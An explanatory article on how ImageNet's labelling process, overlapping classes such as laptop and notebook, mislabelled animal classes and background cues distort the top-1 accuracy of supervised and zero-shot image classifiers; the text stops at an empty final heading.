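# How mismatched labels and training images distort the evaluation of image classifiers

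## How ImageNet got its labels and how classifiers are scored on them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names the class of thing it shows, such as "fountain" or "tiger". Researchers train and compare classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The standard score compares a classifier's answer only with the one label stored for each test photograph. If a photograph of a portable computer is labelled "notebook, notebook computer", a classifier that answers "laptop, laptop computer", another ImageNet class, scores zero. Most people would accept that answer, but it scores the same as "container ship".

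*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definitions behind the two classes. A laptop is "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap", and a notebook is "a small compact portable computer", so one photograph can easily satisfy both. ImageNet stores a single class with each image, called its original label. Only "notebook" counts as correct for this picture because of how people assembled the dataset.

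### From a dictionary to a million labels

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into a "synset" (short for synonym set), gives each synset a brief definition called a gloss, and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. Unlike a plain word list, WordNet separates the different meanings of a word, so the crane that flies and the crane on a building site have different entries. It also provided a definition of each class, consisting of a name and a gloss meant to settle which objects belong.

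Deng and colleagues collected candidate pictures by searching for each synset's synonyms on several image search engines. Each query returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures, so the team added more queries. If a word from the parent synset also appeared in the target synset's gloss, they added it to the query. For example, the gloss of "whippet" mentions a dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average. Only about one in ten web search results matches the query, so they had to discard most of the candidates.

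Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw sets of candidate pictures with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and judged whether each picture contained an object of that synset. The instructions encouraged them to accept pictures regardless of clutter, the number of objects in view or whether something partly hid them. Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes depended on the class. For each synset, at least ten people first voted on a sample of pictures, and Deng and colleagues used those votes to estimate the probability that a picture with a given tally belonged to the synset. With one "yes" and no "no" votes, the probability was 85% for "cat" but only 69% for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the probability passed a preset threshold.

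Workers approved or rejected a proposed label rather than choosing between classes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the search query had already fixed the label before anyone saw the picture, and that the workers did not know what the other classes were. A worker who sees a portable computer next to the notebook gloss correctly says yes, and would presumably have said yes to the laptop gloss too. Whether the original label is notebook or laptop therefore depends on which query happened to return the picture.

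Fine distinctions cause similar errors. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and Tsipras and colleagues argue that a non-expert who is shown a terrier of the wrong breed, with no other breed to choose from, will probably approve it. Collecting more votes does little to help, because it corrects the mistakes of individual workers but not those that most workers would make.

### The thousand classes and the set that serves as the test

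Most research uses only the part of ImageNet that the organisers of a yearly competition fixed as a common benchmark. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the official account. The organisers chose 1,000 synsets under the rule that none could be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so the list could not include both "dog" and "whippet". In 2010, the first year, they drew the synsets at random and then removed the obscure ones. In 2012 they replaced 90 synsets with dog breeds, which brought the number of breeds to 120, and the list has not changed since. The ancestor rule prevents only one kind of overlap. It allows both "laptop" and "notebook", which are close in meaning, because neither is an ancestor of the other.

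The 2012 version has three parts:

| Part | Images | Images per class | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | public |
| Validation set | 50,000 | 50 | public |
| Test set | 100,000 | 100 | withheld |

The organisers kept the test labels secret so that nobody could tune a classifier to them. Teams submitted their answers to a server, which returned a score, and the number of attempts was limited. The validation labels were public, so anyone could score a classifier on them without limit. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that most publications report accuracy on the validation set, which in practice serves as the test set. Each class has only 50 validation images, so one doubtful image can change the score of its class by two percentage points. A whole class makes up only a tenth of a percentage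 point of the overall score, so even serious problems in one class barely affect the total.

Training and validation images also have different origins. According to Recht and colleagues, the training images came from several search engines and the validation images almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kisel and colleagues add that the organisers collected the validation images up to three years later. Even with the same class definition, the two sets can differ in dataset composition, which is what the images in a class show, including the type of object, its state, the viewpoint and the surroundings.

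Russakovsky and colleagues checked the labels of 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. Researchers who later relabelled the validation set found far higher error rates. Part of the reason may be the question reviewers had to answer, since it is easier to confirm that a named object is present than to establish that no other class fits as well or better.

### Top-1 accuracy

A classifier for ImageNet gives each of the 1,000 classes a score, and its first answer is the class with the highest one. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which that first answer equals the label used for scoring, in the standard case the original label:

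top-1 accuracy = (images whose first answer equals the label) ÷ (all images)

There is no partial credit, and the competition's organisers knew that this could be unfair. Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much, so they settled for one label per image. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture that contains both a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A classifier cannot determine from the picture which fruit the label names. To address this, the organisers used top-5 scoring, which counts an image as correct if its label is among the classifier's five best answers. They also tried a hierarchical error, which penalises confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the competing entries in the same order, and from 2012 the competition used only top-5.

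Top-5 scoring would accept the "laptop" answer if "notebook" were among the classifier's next four guesses. But it is also too lenient, since a classifier can rank four absurd answers above the right one and still pass. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) still describes top-1 accuracy on the validation set as the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, and most researchers compute it with the 2012 labels.

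### Supervised and zero-shot classifiers

Two kinds of classifier are scored on this test, and a doubtful label affects them differently. A supervised classifier learns from ImageNet's own training images and labels. Its classes are just 1,000 numbered outputs, so it doesn't use the words "laptop" and "notebook". Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the stored labels, using anything in the images that helps. If the images labeled "notebook" tended to have plain white backgrounds, the classifier could learn to use the background, and doing so would raise its score.

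A zero-shot classifier matches images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known example. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training uses large batches of images with their accompanying texts, and it moves the embeddings of each true pair closer together and the embeddings of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify an ImageNet picture, the user inserts each of the 1,000 class names into a phrase such as "A photo of a ...", computes the embeddings of the phrases and the picture, and picks the class whose phrase has the embedding closest to the picture's.

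A zero-shot classifier's results therefore depend on how each class name is worded. The word "crane" caused a problem for CLIP because WordNet has separate entries for the bird and the machine, but the text network can't distinguish them from the word alone. Where ImageNet's use of a class name differs from its ordinary meaning, a supervised classifier can learn that use from the training images, while a zero-shot classifier can follow it only if someone rewrites the name. A gap in accuracy between the two may therefore reflect familiarity with ImageNet's labelling practices as well as skill at recognising things.

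### Images made to fool a classifier

The original label is also used to test how easily someone can mislead a classifier on purpose. An adversarial example is an image that someone has created or altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a classifier takes for a gibbon after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record.

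That is a small-perturbation attack. In its common form the attacker sets a limit, ε, on how far any pixel value may move. The classifier's parameters show in which direction to nudge each pixel so as to make the desired error more likely. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and repeats the procedure, always staying within the limit:

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j,

where x is the original picture and x′ the altered one. An attacker who cannot see the parameters can build the image against other classifiers and hope that it carries over, which it often does.

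An unrestricted attack can make large, plainly visible changes to a picture, as long as a person would still give it the same name. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) lists recolouring a background wall, changing an object's texture, and editing a picture's compressed representation inside an image generator and then decoding it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) also includes rotating the picture and searching for inputs that the classifier happens to get wrong.

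Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any answer other than the original label. A targeted attack must produce a class chosen in advance, as when Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures of cats until classifiers labelled them as dogs. Either kind of attack can use small or unrestricted changes. If a picture is labelled "notebook", an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the answer to "laptop", whereas a targeted attack aimed at "broccoli" has to cause a real mistake.

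Every attack that starts from an existing picture relies on the assumption that the altered image keeps the original's label. Elsayed and colleagues explicitly assume that their small changes cannot alter the true class, and they count an altered image as misclassified if the answer differs from the label that people gave the clean image. This approach requires that the depicted object is still recognisable as what it was, and that the original label was correct and the only correct one. A small ε makes the first condition plausible, and for unrestricted attacks researchers can ask human judges. Limiting the pixel changes does nothing to ensure the second condition, because it concerns the image before it was altered.

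Fazlija and colleagues include this second claim in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. The definition covers only images that have exactly one correct label and that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Without the single-label condition, they explain, an attacker could claim success for moving the classifier from one valid label to another. Brown and colleagues had avoided this problem in their contest by having classifiers tell birds from bicycles in pictures meant to be unambiguous. The later contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) used ImageNet pictures, which nobody had selected for having a single correct label.

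Images generated from scratch have no original to take a label from. Crowd workers labeled the ones in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018).

### Wrong labels, several right labels and unstated conventions

A label mismatch occurs when the original label is scored as the only correct answer but is not. This can happen in three ways.

The label may be wrong, in which case replacing it fixes the problem. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph labelled "pier" whose subject is a suspension bridge, which has its own class. A classifier is marked wrong for answering "suspension bridge" and right for answering "pier".

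An image can have several correct labels. One ImageNet photograph labeled "barbershop" does show a barbershop, but it also shows a wall clock, a vase and a television, which are all ImageNet classes too. A single object can also fit two class names, as a portable computer fits both "laptop" and "notebook". In these cases the original label is correct, and replacing it would only cause a different correct answer to be marked wrong, so the scoring has to accept more than one answer.

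A label may also follow a convention that the class name does not express. Kisel and colleagues found that all the validation images labeled "canoe" show kayaks, and ImageNet has no class for kayaks. These labels are wrong by the dictionary, but a classifier that has learned from the training images that ImageNet puts kayaks under "canoe" will score well. When there is no better class for such images, renaming or redefining the class makes more sense than correcting the labels one at a time.

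These cases are not always distinct. The notebook photograph has several right labels if the two classes contain the same sort of picture. If ImageNet's notebooks differ from its laptops in some regular way, such as the age of the machines or how people photographed them, the label also depends on an unstated convention. Telling which is true requires examining the pictures, because the glosses don't contain this information.

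## The laptop and notebook classes

Several groups that re-examined ImageNet's labels singled out the laptop and notebook classes. Their findings are relevant to whether the two classes contain the same kind of picture, which the glosses don't settle.

### Two overlapping definitions

WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer that fits on a lap, and a notebook as a small, compact portable computer. Kisel and colleagues treat the laptop definition as a subset of the notebook definition, because a computer that fits on a lap is small and portable and so is also a notebook. It is at least as plausible that the notebook definition is the subset, because any compact computer can rest on a lap, but so can a bulky one with a large screen.

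Kisel and colleagues asked language models how "laptop" and "notebook" differ. According to the answers, "laptop" used to mean a machine with a larger screen and more powerful hardware, and "notebook" a slimmer and lighter one, but people now use the words interchangeably. Even someone who kept to the older usage would have to judge weight and computing power from a photograph, often with nothing nearby to show the machine's size.

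### How annotators judged the pair

Tsipras and colleagues report that the Wikipedia links shown to annotators for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" overlapped, so looking the words up was unlikely to help. They count this as an error in the task's setup, in addition to the similarity between the classes.

Tsipras and colleagues also repeated the original yes-or-no task on 10,000 validation images, asking about several candidate labels for each image. For some pairs of classes, annotators regularly accepted both labels on images from either class. Classifiers could still separate some of these pairs, probably because the image searches had returned different pictures for the two names. On other pairs, even the best classifiers of the time scored below 40% and did little better than chance at telling the two classes apart. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the searches had mixed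 pictures of the two classes and that the annotators could not sort them. They mention the Wikipedia links while explaining the classifiers' failure, which suggests but does not establish that laptop and notebook are among the pairs that classifiers cannot separate.

In the original task, a worker who approved "notebook" had not been shown "laptop" as an alternative. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) removed this limitation when they relabelled the validation set for *Are we done with ImageNet?* Their raters saw up to eight candidate names next to a picture and judged whether each one applied. The resulting labels are called ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"). The paper shows three photographs of portable computers, two originally labelled "laptop" and one "notebook", all of which received both labels. Beyer and colleagues list the pair among ImageNet's "unresolvable distinctions" and describe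 such classes as indistinguishable in meaning and appearance.

The ReaL result is good evidence that ordinary people do not separate the two classes even when shown both names. It is weaker evidence that the pictures have no consistent differences, because nobody asked the raters to look for any.

### What a zero-shot classifier answers

Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, on the training images for both classes, about 1,300 in each, and recorded how often it gave each answer. The last column below combines the two computer classes.

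| Original label | Answered "laptop" | Answered "notebook" | Answered another class | Answered either computer class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| notebook | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% | 83.0% |

OpenCLIP answered "notebook" more often than "laptop" on pictures labelled "laptop". It was right on barely a third of these pictures by the standard score, compared with 86.1% of all training images. Most of its errors were "notebook" answers, since four in five of all its answers named one of the two classes.

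Kisel and colleagues describe the errors within the pair as not far from random guessing. Excluding answers that named other classes, OpenCLIP matched the original label about 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But it answered "notebook" for 66% of the notebook pictures and only 45% of the laptop pictures. With this many images, a gap of 21 percentage points is far too large to be an accident of sampling, so the two classes probably differ in some systematic way.

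The table doesn't show what the difference is. It could be the age of the machines, the background, the camera angle or several things at once. It may also come from how people write captions. ImageNet's searches were for pictures that web pages associated with the word "notebook", and classifiers like OpenCLIP learn from pictures and the text that accompanies them. If sellers tended to use "notebook" for a certain style of product photograph, both ImageNet's labels and OpenCLIP's predictions could reflect that.

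Almost a fifth of the answers fall outside the pair, and Kisel and colleagues connect these instead with pictures that show several objects. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including "keyboard", "monitor", "printer", "desk", "laptop" and "notebook". Treating the two computer classes as one would not help a classifier that answered "desk".

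### The effect of the name

In another experiment, Kisel and colleagues changed only the text that OpenCLIP compared with the images. With the WordNet name "notebook, notebook computer", the model classified 16% of the notebook images correctly. With "notebook computer", from a list of names that CLIP's developers wrote for their own tests, it classified 66% correctly. The class has 50 validation images, so the number of correct answers rose from 8 to 33.

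The likely reason is that "notebook" usually means a pad of paper. The WordNet name begins with that word alone, which probably moved the phrase's embedding towards stationery and away from computers. The shorter name is less ambiguous. The change would not affect a supervised classifier, which does not use the names.

OpenCLIP was equally good at recognising portable computers in both runs, but the wording used for the class fitted the pictures in the ImageNet class better in one run than in the other. The wording of neighbouring classes matters too. A better phrase for "notebook" can lead the model to choose "notebook" for pictures it would otherwise have classified as "laptop", including pictures labelled "laptop".

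The large improvement in the notebook class may partly be a shift of errors to the laptop class, which someone looking only at the notebook figure would miss. Kisel and colleagues list only the five classes that gained most from the new names, and "laptop" is not one of them. The confusion table gives 65.8% for notebook images, almost the same as the 66% for the shorter name, which suggests that the table is based on that name too. If so, the name that improved the notebook result left the laptop class at 35.8%.

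In the overall score, the gain on the notebook images amounts to only 0.05 percentage points.

### Merging the classes or accepting both answers

Kisel and colleagues see two possible remedies: merging the classes into one with 2,600 training images, or changing the scoring so that it doesn't penalize swaps between laptop and notebook.

Kertész (2021), in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, merged the two classes, arguing that a separate notebook class adds needless noise to training because people use either name for the same computer. He copied the notebook images into the laptop class and left only a black placeholder image in the notebook class, so that newly trained classifiers would still have 1,000 outputs and work with existing software. He did the same with about twenty other classes. He expected little effect on measured performance because he estimated that the affected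 images made up roughly 0.04% of the dataset. That estimate looks too low, as the notebook class alone holds about 0.1% of the training images.

When a test set merges the two classes, none of its images are labeled "notebook", but a classifier trained on the original classes can still predict that label. Evaluators therefore have to convert its predictions to the new labels before scoring them.

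Accepting both answers avoids this. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, keep all 1,000 classes and draw up a list E of pairs that count as equivalent. If Lᵢ is the set of labels that annotators gave image i, the set of answers that count as correct is

Lᵢ* = Lᵢ ∪ {b : {a, b} is in E for some label a in Lᵢ}.

Under this rule, each label's equivalent also counts as correct. If annotators marked a picture "notebook" and "computer keyboard", a classifier may also answer "laptop". The rule would raise accuracy in the OpenCLIP table from 35.8% to 80.4% on the laptop images and from 65.8% to 83.0% on the notebook images. Overall accuracy would rise by about 0.06 percentage points, because the rule affects only two classes.

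The 2026 study applies this rule to both the original and the new labels, so the new labels gain no advantage in its comparisons merely because a swap between the two classes counts as correct. Kisel and colleagues justify treating the classes as equivalent by arguing that the words now mean the same thing, the two are nearly impossible to tell apart by sight, and both classes have the same image content.

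Volkov and colleagues use the same rule for ReImageNet, their new annotation of the validation set. They told annotators to pick one of the two names and use it consistently, and the scoring adds the other. This saves work, but the new labels don't record which pictures were originally labeled as laptops and which as notebooks, so checking whether the two groups differ requires the original labels.

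### The closed lid

One possible difference between the images in the two classes is whether the computer is open or closed, although this doesn't make it a different kind of object. ImageNet's searches could have returned closed computers more often for "notebook" than for "laptop", for example if shops advertised slim computers as "notebooks" and photographed them closed. The workers would have had no reason to reject those pictures, because neither gloss mentions the lid.

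A supervised classifier could learn such a pattern without anyone intending it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the two classes are equally large, and 30% of the notebook pictures but only 5% of the laptop pictures show a closed machine. Then 30 of every 35 closed machines (86%) would have the label "notebook", and 95 of every 165 open machines (58%) would have the label "laptop". A classifier that could use only the position of the lid would be most accurate if it labeled closed machines "notebook" and open ones "laptop".

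Write c_N for the share of closed machines among the notebook pictures and c_L for the share among the laptop pictures. The accuracy of this rule over both classes is

(c_N + 1 − c_L) ÷ 2,

which is 62.5% with the numbers above. The classifier would be right on closed notebooks and open laptops, and wrong on open notebooks and closed laptops. It would score 95% on the laptop class and only 30% on the notebook class. So the lid could help even if most notebooks were open, as long as closed machines were more common in one class than in the other. A real classifier would combine the lid with any other cues it had picked up.

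The lid is only a possible mechanism, because none of the studies discussed above counts open and closed lids in the two classes. The studies do provide evidence that supervised classifiers learn ImageNet's labelling habits in general. Beyer and colleagues worked out how well a classifier would score if it knew every acceptable label for a picture and chose one at random. For a picture labelled "notebook", "laptop" and "computer keyboard", such a classifier would match the original label one time in three. On 253 classes with ambiguous labels, including laptop and notebook, the best classifiers did better than random choice. For "desktop computer", random choice would score about 30%, and two of the classifiers scored 71%.

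Some of that advantage could come from naming the most prominent object in the picture, which random choice ignores. Prominence cannot help a classifier choose between "laptop" and "notebook", because both name the same object. To pick the stored label reliably, a classifier would need some other cue, such as the lid. Beyer and colleagues give no separate figures for this pair, so their result does not show that classifiers have found such a cue.

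There is also evidence that the two classes aren't cleanly divided into open and closed computers. If nearly all the notebooks were closed and nearly all the laptops open, annotators who browsed both classes should have noticed, and Kisel and colleagues probably wouldn't have concluded in 2026 that the image content was the same. A milder imbalance could easily go unnoticed. It could explain the difference between the two rows of the OpenCLIP table, but a difference in age or background would explain it equally well.

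The rule would improve the score only if it also held in the test images. The organisers tried to repeat the original collection process for those images but gathered them up to three years later, so the two sets can differ. If closed notebooks were common in the training images but rare in the test images, a classifier could learn the rule and gain little from it in the test.

People have no reason to adopt the rule, since they still call a laptop a laptop after shutting it. A zero-shot classifier would follow the rule only if web captions did. One language-trained model did not follow it in a small example from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a study of how models that handle both images and text deal with unclear or mistaken instructions. Given the task of closing a computer and storing it away, Qwen2.5 described two laptops on a desk and wrote that "the laptop on the right is closed".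 It used the same word for the open machine and the closed one, though this is a single answer and the model was not choosing between ImageNet's class names.

If a supervised classifier had learned the rule, its standard score would rise for reasons that have little to do with recognising computers. For a closed machine labelled "notebook", the classifier's answer would count as correct, while a person's answer of "laptop" would count as wrong. An attacker who edited the picture of an open laptop to close its lid might change the classifier's answer to "notebook", which most people would still accept.

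Checking the test images for the imbalance would take little work, because the two classes have only 100 validation pictures between them. To find out whether a classifier relies on the lid, researchers could photograph the same computers open and closed and compare the labels it assigns. Photographs of open computers alone would not be enough, because a classifier that relied on the lid would label them all "laptop", as many people would.

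## Other classes whose pictures do not match their names

The laptop and notebook classes do contain portable computers, but some other ImageNet classes are full of things their names do not cover. Researchers have examined several of these classes closely.

### Unclear and lost definitions

WordNet defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat". ImageNet also has a "tabby" class, defined as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black". Some dictionaries treat stripes as a kind of mottling, so a striped grey cat fits both definitions. "Tiger cat" is also a common name for several small wild cats of Central and South America, which have their own entry in WordNet. Kisel and colleagues found domestic cats, wild cats and many tigers in the "tiger cat" class, even though tigers have a separate ImageNet class.

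OpenCLIP predicted "tabby" for 57.2% of the training images labelled "tiger cat", "tiger" for 23.8%, and "tiger cat" for only 6.9%. Kisel and colleagues take the 23.8% as an estimate of how many of the images show tigers. Nobody counted the tigers, but the estimate is plausible because OpenCLIP predicted "tiger" for 99.2% of the images in the tiger class and for none in the tabby class. The 6.9% doesn't mean that few of the images fit the gloss, since "tabby" and "tiger cat" are both acceptable names for a striped house cat.

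If the two classes are equally large, these images include about four tigers labelled "tiger" for every one labelled "tiger cat". A supervised classifier trained on them would therefore do best to label a tiger "tiger", but the standard score counts that as wrong when the original label is "tiger cat". The classifier could match those labels only by using some other pattern, such as the style of the photographs.

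WordNet defines a "sunglass" as "a convex lens that focuses the rays of the sun", used for lighting fires. According to Kisel and colleagues, the images in the "sunglass" class show sunglasses, which also have their own class, "sunglasses, dark glasses, shades". A classifier that followed the WordNet definition would get nearly every image in the "sunglass" class wrong. A supervised classifier can do better, but to separate the two classes it has to rely on incidental differences between their pictures.

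Volkov and colleagues found a similar substitution in "ear, spike, capitulum". WordNet's definition refers to spikes of grain, but most of the pictures show corn. The team's annotators reversed the original procedure by looking through each class's pictures before writing its definition. Where the name and the pictures disagreed, the team preferred to rename the class and keep the pictures, which made many previously wrong labels correct.

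### Classes full of the wrong animals

Renaming is less useful when a class mixes several species. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the 200 validation images in four classes from the weasel family:

| Original label | Labels correct | What many of the other images show |
|---|---|---|
| weasel | 44% | polecats (16%), domestic ferrets (10%), minks, otters and badgers (6% each) |
| mink | 68% | animals too unclear to identify (30%) |
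| polecat | 32% | domestic ferrets (40%) |
| black-footed ferret | 2% | domestic ferrets (80%) |

The share of correct labels in the mink class may be higher than 68%, because the expert could not identify most of the remaining animals and some of them may be minks. The other figures depend partly on how strictly one reads the class names. WordNet defines "weasel" as a small carnivore with short legs and a long body, which also describes minks, polecats and ferrets. The full name of the black-footed ferret class is "black-footed ferret, ferret, Mustela nigripes", and "ferret" on its own usually means the pet. If the class covers only Mustela nigripes, 2% of its labels are correct, compared with 82% if it also includes pet ferrets.

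Domestic ferrets have no class, but at least 65 of the 200 images show one, with 40 labelled "black-footed ferret", 20 "polecat" and 5 "weasel". A classifier that answered "black-footed ferret" for every pet ferret would score 80% on that class even if it recognised no black-footed ferrets, while a zoologist who used the name only for the wild species would score 2%. Kisel and colleagues report that many training labels in these classes are also wrong, so a supervised classifier could easily learn to label pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets.

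In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) carried out a much broader audit, covering all 269 ImageNet classes of living wild animals and their 13,450 validation images. They recruited 20 specialists with at least graduate-level education in the relevant field. The specialists first judged whether each class was clearly defined and whether it overlapped with another. They then judged whether each image was correctly labelled, whether people or other animals were present, and whether it was too blurry to identify. For most groups of animals, two or three specialists worked independently. The majority answer was used, and ties counted in favour of the original label.

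By this count, 12.3% of the labels were wrong, though the true rate may be somewhat higher because of the tie rule. The measured rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half of the labels were wrong. The specialists found 11.5% of the classes unclear and 11.9% overlapping with others. Classes meant for a single species had a higher error rate (15.5%) than broader ones (9.2%).

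The audit largely confirms the result for the black-footed ferret. Luccioni and Rolnick mention two correct images in their text, but their table gives an error rate of 98%, which means only one of the 50 is correct. Almost all the others show pet ferrets indoors. The wild species is endangered and nocturnal, so image searches probably returned photos of the far more common pet, and the workers approved them.

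Other classes went wrong for different reasons:

- **Similar animals.** In the "crane" class, 22% of the images show herons and egrets. In the "centipede" class, 60% of the labels are wrong, and most of those images show millipedes or furry caterpillars.
- **Geography.** The "goldfinch" class refers to a species of Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its labels are wrong, mostly because the pictures show the American goldfinch.
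- **Misread names.** "Kit fox" is a species, but a kit is also a young fox, and 92% of the images show the young of other species. "Leaf beetle" is a family of beetles, and 52% of its images are wrong, mostly because they show other beetles sitting on leaves.

If the training images have the same faults, a supervised classifier could score well by predicting "kit fox" for any fox cub and "leaf beetle" for any beetle on a leaf. Some of the beetles labeled "leaf beetle" are ladybugs, which have their own class, so a classifier that correctly predicted "ladybug" would be marked wrong.

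Even specialists could not always say where a class ends. One told Luccioni and Rolnick that calling a katydid, a relative of the cricket, a "cricket" isn't necessarily incorrect, because it depends on how one defines the class. Some of the audit's error rates therefore reflect a choice of definition as well as mistakes by the original workers.

### Training and test images that differ

Luccioni and Rolnick examined only validation images, but a class's training images can differ from its validation images. The validation images of the "canoe" class all show kayaks, while its training images show mostly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats. With the class name "canoe", OpenCLIP classified 24 of the 50 validation images correctly. When Kisel and colleagues changed the name to "kayak", it classified all 50 correctly.

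As with the notebook class, the name caused the low score. The perfect score is slightly inflated, though, because Kisel and colleagues found their new names by trial and error and ImageNet has no competing kayak class. A supervised classifier is marked correct when it labels these kayaks as canoes, but its score is no evidence that it can recognise an actual canoe, because the test contains none.

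In the "planetarium" class the labels are correct, but 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. The building also appears many times in the training set, alongside a wider range of planetariums. A supervised classifier that had learned to recognise only this building would score 68% on the class. New pictures would fix the problem, but scores on them would not be comparable with older results.

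Such repetition has little effect on the overall score. Kisel and colleagues found 269 validation images with near-duplicates in the training set, such as the same object from a slightly different angle. Removing them raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a supervised classifier, only from 85.56% to 85.59%.

Exact duplicates matter more because the training set contains copies of 797 validation images, labelled differently from the originals. A supervised classifier that had memorised the training copy would be marked wrong on the validation image. Without these images, EfficientNetV2's accuracy rose to 86.51%, and OpenCLIP's rose from 84.61% to 85.27%.

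### Companions and backgrounds

Even when the labels are correct, a classifier can succeed without recognising the object if photos of it nearly always include the same other subject. Anglers, for example, like to pose with their catch. Luccioni and Rolnick found people in 61.6% of the images in five fish classes (tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar), compared with 6.7% of all the wildlife images.

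*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) shows that a classifier can learn this association. The method makes limited changes to a picture that increase the classifier's confidence in a chosen class. When the chosen class was "tench", some of the changed pictures acquired human fingers or faces. The classifier evidently treated hands as a sign of a tench, though it may not have needed them to recognize one.

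*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) reports a direct test with new photographs from Google Images. The classifier recognised 40 out of 40 tench held by people and 39 out of 40 in a net, but it was less accurate on tench underwater. An earlier study had therefore been too broad in suggesting that the classifier failed whenever nobody was holding the fish. However, a net is also a sign of fishing, so the photographs of netted tench still contained a clue that someone had caught the fish.

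#### Removing the object

In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) studied 15 classes whose objects are especially strongly associated with other things in their pictures, including dog sled, ski, hockey puck, balance beam, snorkel and the space bar of a keyboard. They chose these classes because, in one network, the five internal features that contributed most to each class all responded to something other than the object. For dog sled, the features responded to dogs, snow and trees.

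They then covered the object with grey, covered its whole bounding box with grey, or replaced the box with a neighbouring patch of the picture. A classifier called DeiT still predicted the original class more than half the time with each treatment, although it had 1,000 classes to choose from. The rate was several times higher than for 20 classes that were more typical.

Covering an object in grey leaves its outline visible, which can help a classifier. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a classifier still recognised 13.3% of 1,000 birds after they were greyed out. The two treatments that covered the whole box avoid this problem. However, a picture of a dog team with no sled may have no correct ImageNet label, and "dog sled" is an understandable guess. The sled experiment shows that the surroundings are often enough to produce that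 answer, but not that the classifier ignores the sled when it is there.

#### Disrupting or replacing the surroundings

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, added random noise to what appeared alongside an object and left the object itself unchanged. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used supervised classifier, fell by 46 percentage points for space bars when the noise covered the other keys, by 42 points for band aids when it covered the fingers, and by 32 points for plates when it covered the food. Singla and Feizi chose these examples to illustrate their method, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

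In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured the average effect of backgrounds across nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. ResNet-50 was right 82.3% of the time when the new background came from the same group as the object, and 76.3% when it came from a random group. Both conditions involve cutting and pasting, so the 6-point difference comes from the background, not the editing. For the other ImageNet-trained classifiers, the difference was about 8 to 14 points.

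Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, returned to the Hard ImageNet classes. They trained separate classifiers on whole images, on crops of the object, and on backgrounds with the object masked out. They tested these classifiers and SigLIP2, a zero-shot classifier, on the original validation images and on a new set with unusual backgrounds.

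| Classifier and input | Original images | Unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, whole image | 97.33% | 81.33% |
| Supervised, object only | 97.79% | 85.93% |
| Supervised, background and object's outline | 97.84% | 79.73% |
| Zero-shot, whole image | 95.33% | 96.22% |

On the original images, the three supervised classifiers score within about half a point of each other, so the standard score does not show whether a classifier recognises the object or its surroundings. On the unusual backgrounds, the whole-image classifier loses 16 points, but the object-only classifier also loses 12, so the new pictures seem to be harder for reasons besides the background. Janouskova and colleagues also used the correct label to locate the object in each picture, which a classifier in normal use could not do. The zero-shot classifier scores slightly lower on the original images but loses nothing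 on the unusual backgrounds.

#### Right answers without the object

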